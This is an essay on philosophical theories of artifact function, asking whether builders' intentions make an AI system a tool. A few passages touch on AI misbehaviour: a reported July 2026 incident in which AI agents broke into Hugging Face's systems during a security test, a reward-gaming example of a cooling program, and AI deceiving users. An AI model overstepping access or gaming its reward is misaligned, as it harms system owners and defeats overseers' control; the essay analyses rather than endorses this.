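# Artifact Function and AI: Do Builders' Intentions Fix What a System Is?

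## The claim that an AI system is a tool because it was built as one

Philosophers use "artifact" to mean something that a person made intentionally and for a purpose. Hammers and toasters are artifacts, and some philosophers count software as well. An artifact's function is what it is for, and philosophers disagree about what determines it. Some say it is the maker's intentions, others how people use the artifact, and others the history that led people to keep making things of that type.

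The disagreement bears on how people talk about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies now sell AI systems that write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many people call such a system a tool, meaning a thing that serves its user's goals and has none of its own. Others call it an agent, meaning roughly a system that selects its actions because they help bring about some outcome. People who prefer "tool" often argue that the system is one because engineers built it to be one. The argument has four steps.

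1. The builders of the system meant to make a tool.
2. What a made thing is depends on what its makers made it to be.
3. So the system is a tool.
4. So it will behave as one.

Few people state all four steps. Step 1 is a factual claim about people, and it is open to doubt because the same companies advertise "agents", though a company can intend its product both to choose its own actions and to serve the customer. Step 2 is a philosophical claim. Step 3 follows only if the makers succeeded in making what they intended, and step 4 also assumes that a thing's behavior conforms to its type.

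### Who argues this way

Rehak (2025) gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a paper about the stories people tell about AI. On his account, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an outcome that could have been different, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He argues that AI systems lack agency because people outside them set their aims. If a chatbot answers the same question differently on two occasions, he attributes this to random parameters that its developers deliberately built in. Until someone builds an artificial general intelligence, he writes, whatever an AI system produces is "primarily the result of design decisions", and he extends this to random factors and errors. He also argues that manufacturers and operators modify a system when it does not fulfill its purpose,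 which underlines its tool-like nature. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller had earlier defended the authority of makers over computers on related grounds.

Rehak makes two arguments. His points about intention and conscious decision concern what the system lacks, and whether they are right doesn't depend on who built it. Only his points about outside aims and repair depend on the system's origin, and the one about repair is weak. Rehak compares AI with other things that organizations have used for their purposes, including cement, differential equations and sniffer dogs. A police force will retrain a sniffer dog that keeps missing its targets, and nobody concludes from this that the dog has no goals of its own. Repair is evidence that somebody holds a thing to a standard, but it doesn't settle what sort of thing it is.

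In *AI is not an agent*, a shorter statement published by the Oxford Internet Institute in August 2025, Margaryan (2025) answers the writer Yuval Harari, who had said in an interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan replies that agents act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which machines cannot currently do. Like Rehak, Margaryan concludes that AI is a tool, but the argument does not rely on the builders' intentions. It depends instead on the assumption that whatever is not an agent is a tool. The argument is also partly advice, since Margaryan wants AI to remain firmly under human control.

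In an article in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also combines description with advice. He calls AI agents "sequence completion engines" that engineers designed "to follow instructions and accomplish goals set by humans", and adds that they must remain so. This demand can still fit the view that design permanently settles what a system is, because his worry is about other designers, chiefly those at the AI company Anthropic, who train their model Claude on a document that leaves open whether it has a moral status of its own. Read that way, his view turns the four-step inference into a policy of building AI systems as tools so that they will be tools. Holden Karnofsky's older proposal for "tool AI" had a similar aim.

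Critics of the industry use step 2 as well. Sherwin (2026) argues in *Which AI myth will we embrace?* that because Anthropic trained Claude to offer a service and companies sell AI as a profit-making tool, any morality they add afterward is "mere window dressing". In this argument too, the original purpose determines what the system is, and later work changes only the surface. Sherwin gives no reason why the earlier intention should outrank the later one when the same company holds both.

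One can deny that AI systems are agents without appealing to their makers. Holtgrave (2025), in *An Agent or a Tool?*, imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The results surprise the painter at first, but with practice the painter learns which commands produce which pictures and comes to treat the robot as another device of the craft. A bystander without that knowledge still sees two artists at work. Holtgrave concludes that when a machine does something unexpected, the user may not understand what it is for. This case for calling AI a tool depends on what users can learn, and Holtgrave admits that it is speculative to suppose they can learn enough about AI. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that language models extend a plot someone else has started and cannot step back to ask whether it makes sense. Evidence about what the models can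 do could refute that argument, but evidence about what their builders wanted could not.

### What it is for, what it is, what it will do

The four steps conflate three questions: what a system is for (its function), what sort of thing it is (its kind), and what it will do (its behavior). A toaster illustrates the difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry traces the standard definition of an artifact back to Aristotle and breaks it into three conditions: someone must make the object intentionally, by modifying materials, and for a purpose. A toaster meets all three, but wood shavings are excluded because they are an unintended by-product of carving. Critics object that each condition is a matter of degree. For example, people wear a path into a lawn without meaning to, and it is hard to say what a deliberate path has that this one lacks.

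A toaster's function is to brown bread. It also warms the kitchen and scatters crumbs, but these are accidental effects, not part of what it is for. If the heating element burns out and the bread comes up white, the toaster malfunctions because it fails to do what it is for. Only something with a function can malfunction, so a stone that does not brown bread is not broken. In an example from Holtgrave, someone tries to use a toaster as a hair dryer and burns their hair. That toaster is not broken either, because drying hair is not its function.

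Judging that something has malfunctioned therefore requires first judging what its function is, and people disagree about the function of AI systems. Rehak holds that a language model's function is to reproduce the formal relations between words in its training texts, and that strictly speaking it cannot make mistakes. A company that sells the same model as a source of answers will count a false answer as a failure, even if the company and Rehak agree on every fact about the output.

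Things with the same function can be different kinds of thing. A dish sponge and a dishwasher both clean dishes, but Dron points out in *Just a metatool?* that the sponge is a tool and the dishwasher an appliance, because the machine manages the washing that a person with a sponge has to do. The example also undermines the argument by elimination, since a dishwasher is neither a tool in Dron's sense nor an agent. People also don't always classify objects by their intended function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson showed that people will classify an object that looks like a chair as a chair even when its maker meant it as a plant stand. Paul Bloom, who thinks the maker's intention does matter to kind, observes that flatirons would still be flatirons even if every one in the world were propping open a door.

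Step 2 is a claim about what kind of thing a system is, and it has serious defenders. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, adopts the view that artifacts belong to the same kind, as airplanes do, only if people designed them for the same technical function. They must also share a principle of operation and a standard arrangement of parts. The paper holds that this approach extends naturally to AI. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats law as a kind of artifact, holds instead that use can change an object's identity over time, so use is the ultimate criterion of its type and the circumstances of its making are irrelevant.

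Amie Thomasson's theory of artifact kinds gives makers' intentions a larger role than most theories do, but even she holds that a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if it is the product of a "largely successful" intention to make something of that kind. On her view, then, a thing is not a tool merely because someone intended to make one.

An artifact can behave in ways its builder did not intend and remain the same kind of thing, as a toaster does when it sets fire to a curtain. The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel argues that there is always a gap between what a builder intends and what results, because every builder relies on processes that nobody designed. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. It classes AI systems as artifacts, things with a form that people impose on them, but still predicts behavior that their makers did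 not intend. If designers specify an end without working out what reaching it will require in a given environment, the system may find effective but unwelcome means. Someone who reasons this way can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

An incident in July 2026 shows how easily the word "design" hides the difference between the task a system was built for and the way it does that task. During a security test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) called this a case of systems "behaving exactly as they were designed to". OpenAI's report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, called the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because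 engineers designed the agents to solve such tests but did not design this way of solving them.

People also run step 4 in reverse, arguing from a system's behavior to whether it is a tool. *Do we have to train AI as a creature*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a remark by the researcher known as Davidad that "tools don't lie to you but creatures do". By this reasoning, an AI system that lies is not a tool. But the post keeps the word "tool" and proposes teaching people about the lying. That preserves step 3 but gives up step 4, because "tool" no longer implies anything about whether the system will deceive its user.

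### Three families of theory

On an intentional theory, an artifact gets its function from its maker's or designer's intentions. Karen Neander holds that the designer need only believe or hope the thing will have a certain effect and select it for that effect. On this view, the first toaster was for browning bread from the start, even if it never worked.

In a use-based theory, an artifact's function depends on how people use it or plan to use it. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's version centers on the use plan, a sequence of actions in which someone uses the artifact to achieve a goal. Because designers usually devise this plan and pass it on to users, they still help determine the artifact's function.

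On an etiological theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why people or nature selected or copied earlier things of its type. A toaster's function is to brown bread because that effect is why manufacturers have kept making toasters. Ruth Millikan calls a function with this kind of history a proper function, and she holds that a new item can derive one from the mechanism or intention that produced it.

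Some philosophers also speak of a system function, the contribution a part now makes to a larger whole, whatever its history. For example, a plate that catches water under a potted plant has this kind of function.

### How a trained model differs from a written program

All three families developed around things like plates and can openers, where a person can usually say why each part is there. The same is true of a hand-written program. A simple junk-mail filter might have a rule that any message from an unknown sender goes to the junk folder if it contains the word "lottery". A programmer chose that rule for a reason and can change it.

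To make a trained model, engineers choose the data, the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output) and a measure of success. An algorithm then sets the model's weights, the numbers that the architecture leaves open, of which a large model has billions. The algorithm typically starts from random weights, measures the error in the outputs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, describes current AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not directly design every detail.

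In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. To build a spam filter, engineers collect thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or not, and training brings the filter's outputs closer to those marks. Language models begin training in much the same way, with the next word of an existing text as the answer. In reinforcement learning, the system instead receives a score, called the reward, for what it does. For a program that controls the cooling in a data center, the reward might be the energy it saves while the thermometers stay below a limit. Training makes the settings that earned a high reward more likely. The reward stands in for what the designers want, but the two can differ. For example, a program that cooled only the thermometers would earn a high reward even if the rest of the data center overheated.

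This limits Rehak's claim that outcomes are the result of design decisions. He is right that people choose the data and the objective, and that these choices are never neutral. But suppose most of the junk mail in the filter's training data happened to be in capital letters. Training may then produce a filter that treats capitals as a sign of junk and blocks a birthday greeting written in them. Engineers chose the messages, but no one chose that rule. Whether the rule is part of the filter's function or an accidental effect, like the warmth of the toaster, depends on the theory of function.

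For each case, from household objects to trained models, we need to ask what the makers intended, what a process of copying or training selected, how people use the thing, and what each theory concludes about its function. The first three answers coincide for a toaster, so the choice of theory hardly matters there, but it begins to matter when those answers differ.

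## The first zipper: function from the maker's intention

The first example of a new invention has a maker but no users or predecessors. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga gives the example of Gideon Sundback, whom he names as the inventor of the zipper. Nobody had copied or worn Sundback's first zipper, but Artiga thinks it already had the function of binding the edges of two pieces of clothing.

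The real history is an even better case. According to an article in American Heritage on Robert Friedel's book about the zipper, Whitcomb Judson of Chicago patented the first such device in 1893, and it "didn't work at all". Judson found a patient backer and kept trying to improve it, but it was still nearly hopeless when Sundback joined the company more than a decade later. Judson's first fastener was the first of its type and didn't work, so its function can't have come from predecessors, successful use or its own abilities. Yet it was surely for fastening something. Otherwise it is hard to say what Judson was trying to fix.

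Ruth Millikan makes the same point with a can opener. Suppose someone builds one that is meant to work in an entirely new way, and it never opens a can. It is still supposed to open cans. In both cases only the maker's intention is left to ground the function, which is why philosophers use prototypes to argue for intentional theories.

Philosophers who ground function in a history of copying can reply that a failed prototype has no function, which is not absurd for a single failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example, the fertility talisman. People have made many talismans to ensure fertility, and if none of them ever worked, nobody ever copied one because it had succeeded. Yet it is hard to accept that they have no function. Beth Preston calls functions that an object could never carry out phantom functions. An intentional theory can explain them, since people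 can intend a thing to do what it cannot do.

### How an intention gives a thing its function

Karen Neander (1991) contrasts artifacts with biological traits. Birds' wings have the function of airfoils because, over a very long history, wings helped birds fly and reproduce. She thinks artifacts don't need such a history because people select things with foresight, so an artifact gets its function immediately. Her theory covers users as well as designers. A woman who takes off her shoe to pound in a nail gives the heel that function at that moment.

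John Searle calls the functions that people assign to things "agentive", as opposed to the "non-agentive" functions of hearts and wings. He also describes status functions, which depend on collective acceptance. A banknote can pay for lunch because people accept that notes from a certain printer count as money in a certain country, not because of its paper and ink. A zipper's function is different, because a jammed zipper won't close even if everyone agrees that it works.

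Lynne Rudder Baker asks more of the maker than Neander does. She classes artifacts as intention-dependent objects, which could not exist if nobody had beliefs or intentions. If a cosmic ray turned a sheet of scrap metal in a swamp red with white lettering, exactly like a stop sign, it would still not be a stop sign on Baker's view. To make one, a person must understand what stop signs are for, know how to construct one, intend to construct one for that purpose, and be reasonably successful. Solís (2025), in *Artifacts’ Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects*, reads both Baker and Simon Evnine as requiring that the first example of a new kind be able to perform its function. Judson's fastener would fail that test, so the first zipper would be the first one that worked.

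Millikan reaches the same verdict on prototypes as Neander, but for a different reason. On her theory, a new item can derive a function from whatever produced it. Her example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before, so that shade can't have been favored in the past. But the mechanism that changes the animal's color helped past chameleons by matching their skin to their surroundings. Its function is to produce colors that hide the animal, so the new brown also has the function of hiding the animal. Millikan calls this a derived proper function.

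Millikan treats intentions in the same way, holding that evolution has given them the function of bringing about whatever they are intentions to bring about. Someone who intends to make a can opener therefore produces something with the derived function of opening cans, just as the chameleon's skin produces a brown with the derived function of camouflage. So Millikan agrees with Neander that the first can opener has a function, but for her the maker's intention counts only because intentions have a history. Her definition doesn't require the producer to be a mind, so anything whose own function is to produce other things for some purpose could pass functions on to them.

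### Whether the maker's intention is enough

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that makers' intentions often reveal an artifact's function but never constitute it. She asks how a goal could get out of someone's head and into a lump of metal, and says this would take "magic or something like it".

Intentional theorists need not claim that a maker's intention adds anything to the metal itself. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas describe an artifact's function as a "highly relational property", which depends on people's beliefs and actions as well as on the object's physical make-up. A letter is addressed to somebody because of what its writer did, and nobody thinks that this adds a mysterious ingredient to the paper. Baker adds that people and their intentions belong to nature, so objects that depend on them are not unnatural. Eaton's objection would also count against her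 own theory, because she grounds function in a history of selection and insists that no physical analysis of the object alone could reveal what it is for.

Her examples of accidents are more troublesome. Teflon and synthetic dye came from failed attempts to make a refrigerant and a malaria treatment. The popsicle came about when Frank Epperson left a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. No one intended to make any of these things. Neander, though, requires only that somebody select a thing for its effect, and Epperson could do that the next morning. Intentional theorists even allow a person to make an artifact without altering anything. In a standard example that Solís describes, someone finds a piece of driftwood, carries it home and makes it a coffee table just by using it as one. These answers save the theory, but they allow a thing to get its function from an intention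 that didn't guide its making.

Eaton's best case is Edison's phonograph of 1877. Edison meant it for dictation, talking books for the blind, teaching public speaking, recording the last words of the dying, and clocks that announced the time. Music was almost an afterthought, and he resisted it when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. If the inventor's intention fixed the function, a phonograph playing a waltz would be a misused dictation machine. Similarly, the cigarette lighter socket in a car is now mainly a power outlet. Eaton compares the gap between intended and actual function to the gap between what a speaker means and what the words mean.

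An intentional theorist can answer that later manufacturers and buyers had intentions too. Artiga counts the intentions of designers, producers and users, as long as they have some control over the object. Someone can't turn the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest just by deciding in his living room that this is what it is for. This reply deals with the phonograph, but anyone who uses it can no longer argue that a thing is for whatever its first builders had in mind. An AI model passes from the company that trains it to companies that build products on it and then to their customers, and all of them can have intentions for it.

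Artiga also gives the example of a totem pole, which can strengthen a group's sense of identity without anyone in the group intending or noticing this. Sociologists following Robert Merton call this a latent function. A purely intentional theory implies that it isn't a function at all, and Artiga counts that against the theory.

Preston objects that people's intentions come from their culture. People come to want and make plates by growing up among them, and only in a culture that has both plates and potted plants could anyone intend to put a plate under a potted plant. She concludes that the same social process produces and reproduces both intentions and objects, so it makes no sense to treat intentions as the independent source of function. This is a good reason to doubt that inventors create functions out of nothing, but it is less clear that it shows intentions play no role in fixing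 function. Judson presumably owed most of his ideas to other people, but his fastener differed from existing ones because of what he was trying to do. A drawback of Preston's position, as Artiga points out, is that she has to give up the phantom functions.

Artiga's own theory is a compromise. In a paradigm case, such as a hammer, people intend the object for a certain effect and have also kept reproducing objects of that type because they had that effect. An object that meets only one of these conditions still has a function, but a marginal one. A working zipper in a shop would be a paradigm case, while Judson's first fastener would be a marginal one. Artiga calls such functions marginal because knowing them helps less in predicting an object's properties. If you know that an umbrella is for keeping off rain, you can work out a good deal about its shape and material, but if you know only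 that an amulet is for warding off the evil eye, you can predict hardly any of its properties.

### A standard that the thing can fail

All these philosophers agree that a function sets a standard, and Eaton points out that without such a standard nobody could say what counts as a repair. A spoon with a hole in it can still scrub pots well, and we call it broken only because it is supposed to hold soup.

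A fastener can malfunction only if "it is for fastening" can be true while "it fastens" is false. For years, Judson's fastener was for fastening but did not fasten. So on any theory that allows for malfunction, "made for X" does not imply "does X". A thing can have a function even if it often fails to perform it. Eaton notes that most of the pellets in a shotgun cartridge hit nothing, but hitting something is still what they are for.

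People rightly expect a new can opener to open cans, but this expectation is supported mostly by the performance of earlier ones and the manufacturer's testing. An ordinary can opener has both its maker's intention and a track record behind it, so it is easy to credit the intention with what the record supports. A prototype has the intention but no track record. The intention is still some evidence of what the prototype will do, since skilled engineers get closer to what they intend than chance would, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often they have succeeded with similar things.

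Suleyman's claim that engineers designed AI agents to follow instructions is best read as a claim about function. If it is true, an agent that ignores an instruction has failed at what it is for. How often agents will ignore instructions is a separate question that only evidence about the agents can settle, so a critic who produces an agent that ignores instructions has not refuted Suleyman's claim.

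The intentional theorists disagree about functions that nothing could perform. In 2013 Ali Razeghi claimed to have invented a time machine, and newspapers described it as a machine for bringing the future to the present but doubted that it could do so. Baker holds that an artifact with an impossible function cannot malfunction. Artiga thinks this goes too far, because the machine is still supposed to do something and doesn't do it. If Baker is right, a system whose builders intend it to do something impossible doesn't malfunction when it fails to do it.

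### From function to kind

"Tool" is a word for a kind of thing, and failure has a different effect on kind than on function. Some philosophers would deny this, because they think that function determines kind. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, calls their view function essentialism and divides it into two claims:

- Every artifact has some function.
- For every kind of artifact there is a function that all members of the kind have and nothing else has.

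Baker holds a version of this view for what she calls technical artifacts, things people make for practical ends. She writes that "an artifact has its proper function essentially".

Juvshik rejects both claims. His counterexamples to the first are doodles, Lego spaceships and a triangle cut out of cardboard for no further purpose. People make these intentionally, but the objects don't seem to be for anything. Randall Dipert would reply that people always make things for some reason, and that the reason gives the object its purpose. Juvshik answers with a story about a man who quarrels with his boyfriend and builds a chair in the garage to calm down. The chair is for sitting on. Building it calmed him, but it would be odd to hand him the chair the next time he was upset. A firm's reason for training a model may likewise be to attract investors, but it doesn't follow that the model is for attracting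 investors.

Against the second claim, he points out that bicycles, tricycles and unicycles have the same function. One can avoid this problem by defining kinds very narrowly, as Crawford Elder does when he treats the Eames 1957 desk chair as a kind. But then "chair" no longer names a kind, and surely neither does a word as broad as "tool". A weaker claim is that all members of a kind share a function, which other kinds may share too. Paul Bloom's example of a boat that its maker never wants to see in the water counts against this claim, because the object looks like a boat and we would call it one.

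Evnine answers that a show boat has two conflicting functions, one from being a boat and one from its maker. Juvshik doubts this, because the maker could rightly protest "That's not what my boat is for!" if someone launched it. The protest doesn't settle the question, since it would make just as much sense if the boat had both functions and the maker cared about only one. But Juvshik has the stronger case in the general argument. Even Evnine doubts that every artifact has a function, and Baker, who considers only artifacts with practical purposes, still has to show that they have those purposes essentially.

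What makes something a chair, then, if its function does not? In Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, the answer is the maker's successful intention to make a chair. This formulation comes largely from Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, who requires the intention to be largely successful and spells out what having it involves. For any kind of artifact K, a person intends to make a K only if

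1. she has a substantive concept of what Ks are,
2. the concept largely matches that of earlier makers of Ks, if there were any, and
3. she intends to realize the concept by giving the object the features that matter for being a K.

Thomasson calls a concept substantive if it supplies criteria of success. She imagines an inventor who says she is making a "whitzool" and, when asked what that is, answers only "one of these." An inventor who said this seriously would not be making any kind of thing. Similarly, a person who doesn't know the rules of chess can't turn a penny into a pawn by deciding that it is "one of those." Bloom's madman, who heaps up some dirt and announces that he has made a chair, does have a concept, but it differs so much from other chair makers' concept that he never intended to make what we call a chair. The features that matter can concern function, structure, appearance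 or history, so decorative chairs can count as chairs.

Evnine objects that Thomasson's wider view makes it too easy to bring new kinds into existence. He defines a "not-thair" as something that exists whenever a person ignores material that could have become a chair. If things exist as soon as the world fits a concept, there have always been not-thairs. Solís argues that Evnine's own theory and Baker's have the same problem. Evnine's objection is a fair warning about labels, because a company can coin a name for a type of product, define it loosely and build something that fits. A buyer then learns no more from the name than from the definition.

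### Building a tool

Suppose engineers set out to make a tool, with no goals of its own, but the model they train comes to pursue an end that nobody gave it. Their intention still gives the model the function of serving its users, just as the useless can opener is still for opening cans. But by Thomasson's condition the model may not be a tool, because the intention to make one failed in a respect that matters for being a tool.

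"Largely" allows for partial failure, but Thomasson doesn't specify how much. A model might do what its users want in nearly every task and pursue something else in a few. If we count tasks, the engineers have largely succeeded in making a tool. But if having no goals of its own is central to the concept of a tool, a few clear exceptions may be enough to show that they haven't. We can't tell from Thomasson's condition which standard is right, because that depends on what "tool" means.

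To conclude that a system is a tool because its builders meant to build one, we need evidence that it has the features of a tool. We would need the same evidence to predict that it will behave as one. Anyone who has this evidence can make the prediction without mentioning the builders, whose intentions are a poor substitute for it.

Thomasson also restricts the condition to words that apply only to artifacts as such. It does not cover "path" or "village", because a path can appear without anyone meaning to make one. It does not cover "agent" either, since people are agents and nobody manufactured them. So even someone who accepts Thomasson's account in full can allow that engineers might produce an agent without intending to.

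A builder who can't say how a model works can still, in one sense, have a substantive concept of what she is building. Thomasson asks for criteria of success, and a person can know what would count as success without knowing how the thing achieves it. Millikan's can opener may work in a way nobody has thought of before. Goodyear found a way to vulcanize rubber when he spilled a mixture on a hot stove, but he knew what he was looking for. An engineer who wants a system that answers questions accurately can check the answers, so she can make a question-answering system without knowing what the weights do.

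"Has no goals of its own" is a harder criterion, because it may concern what goes on inside the model. Thomasson lets a maker's ideas develop during the work, as long as she ends up with a concept by which "the final product can be evaluated for success". The engineer has such a concept if by a goal she means something she can test for in behavior, such as continuing to pursue a result after the user has told the system to stop. If she means an inner state that she could not recognize in the weights, it is doubtful that she has such a concept. She is then closer to the inventor of the whitzool, because she can point to the model and call it a tool but cannot say what would show her to be wrong.

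Other intentional theorists require more than Thomasson. Baker requires the maker to know how to construct the thing, and Houkes and Vermaas require a justification, based on the thing's physical capacities, for believing that it will do its job. Engineers who know that a certain training method produces accurate answers meet Baker's requirement for a question-answering system. To meet it for a tool, they would also need to know how to train a model that acquires no goals of its own.

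## Plates, pipe cleaners and aspirin: function from use

People often use things in ways their makers never planned. They put dinner plates under flowerpots to catch the water. Children twist pipe cleaners into spiders and flowers, and shops now sell them mostly for that purpose. Aspirin began as a painkiller, but many people take a small dose every day to prevent blood clots.

In each case, either the thing has acquired a new function or people are only using it as something else. Most of us would probably say the plate is still for food, pipe cleaners are now for crafts, and aspirin is for both pain and clots. A theory of function should explain why these answers differ.

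Neander's theory has trouble separating what a thing is for from what somebody happens to be doing with it. If anyone who selects a thing for an effect gives it that function, the plate gets the function of catching water as soon as someone puts it under the pot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intentional theorists can draw the line only by finding some difference between the intention that gives a thing its function and the intention to use it for something. It adds that biologists seldom face this problem. Pigeons in a laboratory may peck buttons to get food, which their beaks did not evolve to do, but such cases are rare in nature, while people improvise with objects all the time.

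### What a thing does in a system

The idea of a system function comes from Robert Cummins's 1975 account. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because pumping is its contribution to circulation, regardless of how hearts came to exist. Likewise, the function of a plate under a flowerpot is to keep the windowsill dry.

This account needs no intentions and no history, but it counts a great many effects as functions. Someone who studies how houses burn down could say that the curtains have the function of carrying flames to the ceiling. The account also rules out malfunction. If a cracked plate lets the water through, it doesn't help keep the windowsill dry, so it has no function there that it could fail to perform.

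Beth Preston therefore uses Cummins's account for only half of her theory, a pluralism in which artifacts have both system functions and Millikan's proper functions. She leaves out derived proper functions, however, so a thing can get a proper function only from a history of reproduction. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it can also have the system function of catching water or, when stacked with others, of pressing moisture out of tofu.

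On this view, when people start reproducing a thing because of its new effect, the copies have a new proper function. A dinner plate under a flowerpot keeps the windowsill dry, but potters don't make dinner plates for that reason, so this use gives the plate only a system function. If a potter noticed customers using plates this way, began making plates for flowerpots, and kept making them because they worked, those plates would have a proper function that dinner plates lack.

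Pipe cleaners have changed function through use. Factories still make them, in bright colors for crafts, because they bend easily and hold their shape. Play-Doh, first sold for cleaning wallpaper, has a similar history. Nobody can say what year the proper function of pipe cleaners changed, because for a long time some customers used them to clean pipes and others used them for crafts. They are still called pipe cleaners, which is a reason not to infer a thing's function from its name.

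Aspirin has kept its old function and gained another. Suppose doctors began advising patients to take ordinary aspirin against clots before any manufacturer had produced it for that purpose. Preston would have to say that those tablets had a new system function in the patients' bodies, while their proper function was still to relieve pain. Preventing clots would become a second proper function only once it was part of the reason for making more of them.

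This account implies Preston's claim that a culture reproduces its purposes along with its objects. A child wants to make a pipe-cleaner spider because a teacher or a craft kit has shown her one. Her wish helps keep the factory in business, and other children pick up the same wish from next year's kits. Crawford Elder similarly says that the history of copying behind a type of artifact acts through the artisan's movements and "shapes his shaping".

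This fits pipe cleaners better than aspirin. Researchers had to suspect that aspirin's effect on clotting could protect patients and then test the idea, so they were not reproducing an existing use. Her account explains well how a new function becomes established, but it explains less well why this use caught on rather than one of the many others that nobody thought to try.

### Use plans and the ICE theory

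Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas begin with what designers and users do. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, state the conditions under which a person justifiably ascribes a function to an object. For daily aspirin the conditions come to this:

1. There is a use plan, a series of considered actions that leads to a goal and involves handling the object. Here the plan is to swallow a low-dose tablet every day in order to prevent heart trouble.
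2. The person believes that the object has a certain physical or chemical capacity, in this case to hinder clotting, and that the plan works partly because of it.
3. She can justify these beliefs by some account, such as the results of clinical trials.
4. She either worked out the plan and passed it on, together with her beliefs about the object, or received it from others who had.

The second condition concerns intentions and beliefs, the third ties them to the object's causal role, and the fourth supplies a history of transmission. Houkes and Vermaas (2010) explain in *The ICE-function theory* that the theory is named after the three older kinds of theory it draws on, the intentional, the causal-role and the evolutionist. In a later chapter, *Theories of Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2023) argue that simply adding the three together keeps their faults or creates new ones. They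 think their own theory succeeds because it starts from one of the three and corrects it with elements of the others.

The use plan separates a function from the other things an object can do. A car transports people, pollutes the air and makes noise, but only its capacity to transport people contributes to the plan that drivers learn. The fourth condition makes the theory stricter than Neander's. The woman who pounds in a nail with her shoe and never tells anyone has neither received a plan for doing so nor passed one on, so she doesn't meet the conditions for ascribing the function of hammering to the heel.

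For Houkes and Vermaas, the designer of an artifact need not be its maker. They take designing to consist mainly of working out a use plan and communicating it, while describing a new object is optional. The doctors who worked out a low daily dose of aspirin were therefore designers in the full sense, even if they never altered a tablet. On this theory, aspirin can have the new function as soon as these doctors pass on a justified plan, even if manufacturers have not yet responded.

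Houkes and Vermaas define proper use as carrying out a plan that has become an institution in a society, usually because acknowledged designers devised and communicated it. Effective use is carrying out a plan that it is practically rational to follow. Prying open a paint can with a screwdriver may be effective, but it isn't the proper use of a screwdriver, even though many people know how to do it. Pressing tofu with plates is similar. Malfunction is possible because acknowledged designers sometimes make mistakes, which can make proper use ineffective.

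The distinction works best when it is clear who the acknowledged designers are, as with medicines. It is less clear who had the authority to make crafts the proper use of pipe cleaners. The theory also needs a way to tell plans apart, which Houkes and Vermaas admit is hard. If one person dips a tea bag up and down in a cup and another leaves one to draw in a pot, their actions differ, but it's hard to say whether the two tea bags are different artifacts.

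### Why function is not the essence

Juvshik's argument against function essentialism relied on doodles, unicycles and a chair that somebody built to calm down. Houkes and Vermaas have a different argument, in the form of a dilemma. A theory of function has to

- distinguish proper functions from accidental features,
- allow for malfunction,
- connect functions with the physical make-up of the object, and
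- leave room for radically new functions.

They argue that no existing theory based purely on a history of selection meets these requirements, and that their own does so only by defining functions through use plans. So either functions don't help us describe how people design and use things, or they do but depend on something more basic. Either way, functions are not the essence of artifacts. They acknowledge that the argument would fail if somebody found a theory that met all four requirements and treated functions as basic. Preston has replied that a theory might reasonably give up one of the requirements.

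If functions depend on use plans, an object's kind may depend on them too. Houkes and Vermaas at first define artifacts as objects with a place in a use plan. On that definition, an aspirin tablet is a painkiller when someone takes it for a headache and a blood thinner when someone takes it to prevent clots. An airplane becomes a museum piece when it goes on exhibit. But water would also become an artifact whenever someone washed her hair with it, which Houkes and Vermaas find hard to accept.

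They then consider the definition many people would give first, that an artifact is whatever somebody intentionally produced for a purpose. This definition excludes water, but it fixes what a thing is "once and for everyone" at the moment of production. It therefore misdescribes aspirin, as well as plate armor, which people no longer wear into battle. It also leaves unclear which of the producers' intentions count. Companies may produce cell phones, cars and laptops to increase their market share, but nobody classes these products together as market-share enlargers.

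Under their final definition, intentional production makes a thing an artifact, and use plans determine what kind of artifact it is. The purpose for which somebody produced it may differ from the purpose in the use plan. If this is right, step 2 of the argument that AI systems are tools holds only for the very general claim that a system is an artifact. The builders don't settle whether it is a tool unless they also keep control of the plans by which people use it.

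### Talismans

A fertility talisman is harder for these theories to handle than for an intentional theory, because these theories take account of what objects do when people use them. On Cummins's account, the talisman has no function in conception because it contributes nothing to it. If it reassures the wearer, it has the system function of reassuring her, but no one who bought it would say that is what it is for. Preston also has to deny it a proper function, along with the amulets, useless medicines and dietary supplements that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists beside it.

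The ICE theory gives a less definite answer. The wearer believes that the talisman can help her conceive, and her elders have passed on a plan for wearing it. She is justified in ascribing that function to it if traditional lore is enough to support her belief, but not if the supporting account has to be medically sound.

Both readings have problems. The lenient one lets any well-established superstition confer a function. The strict one has odd results for medicines. Suppose that doctors recommend a drug on good evidence and a larger trial later shows it to be useless. People could justifiably ascribe the function of treating the illness to the drug before the trial but not after it, although the tablets are the same. We would normally say that the drug was always for the illness and never worked.

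Houkes and Vermaas distinguish proper use from effective use, so they can describe part of this case without deciding what function, if any, the talisman has. A community can insist on a right way to wear a talisman even though no way of wearing it affects fertility. Their theory then explains how the object can be subject to a standard, but it doesn't fully explain why the standard concerns fertility.

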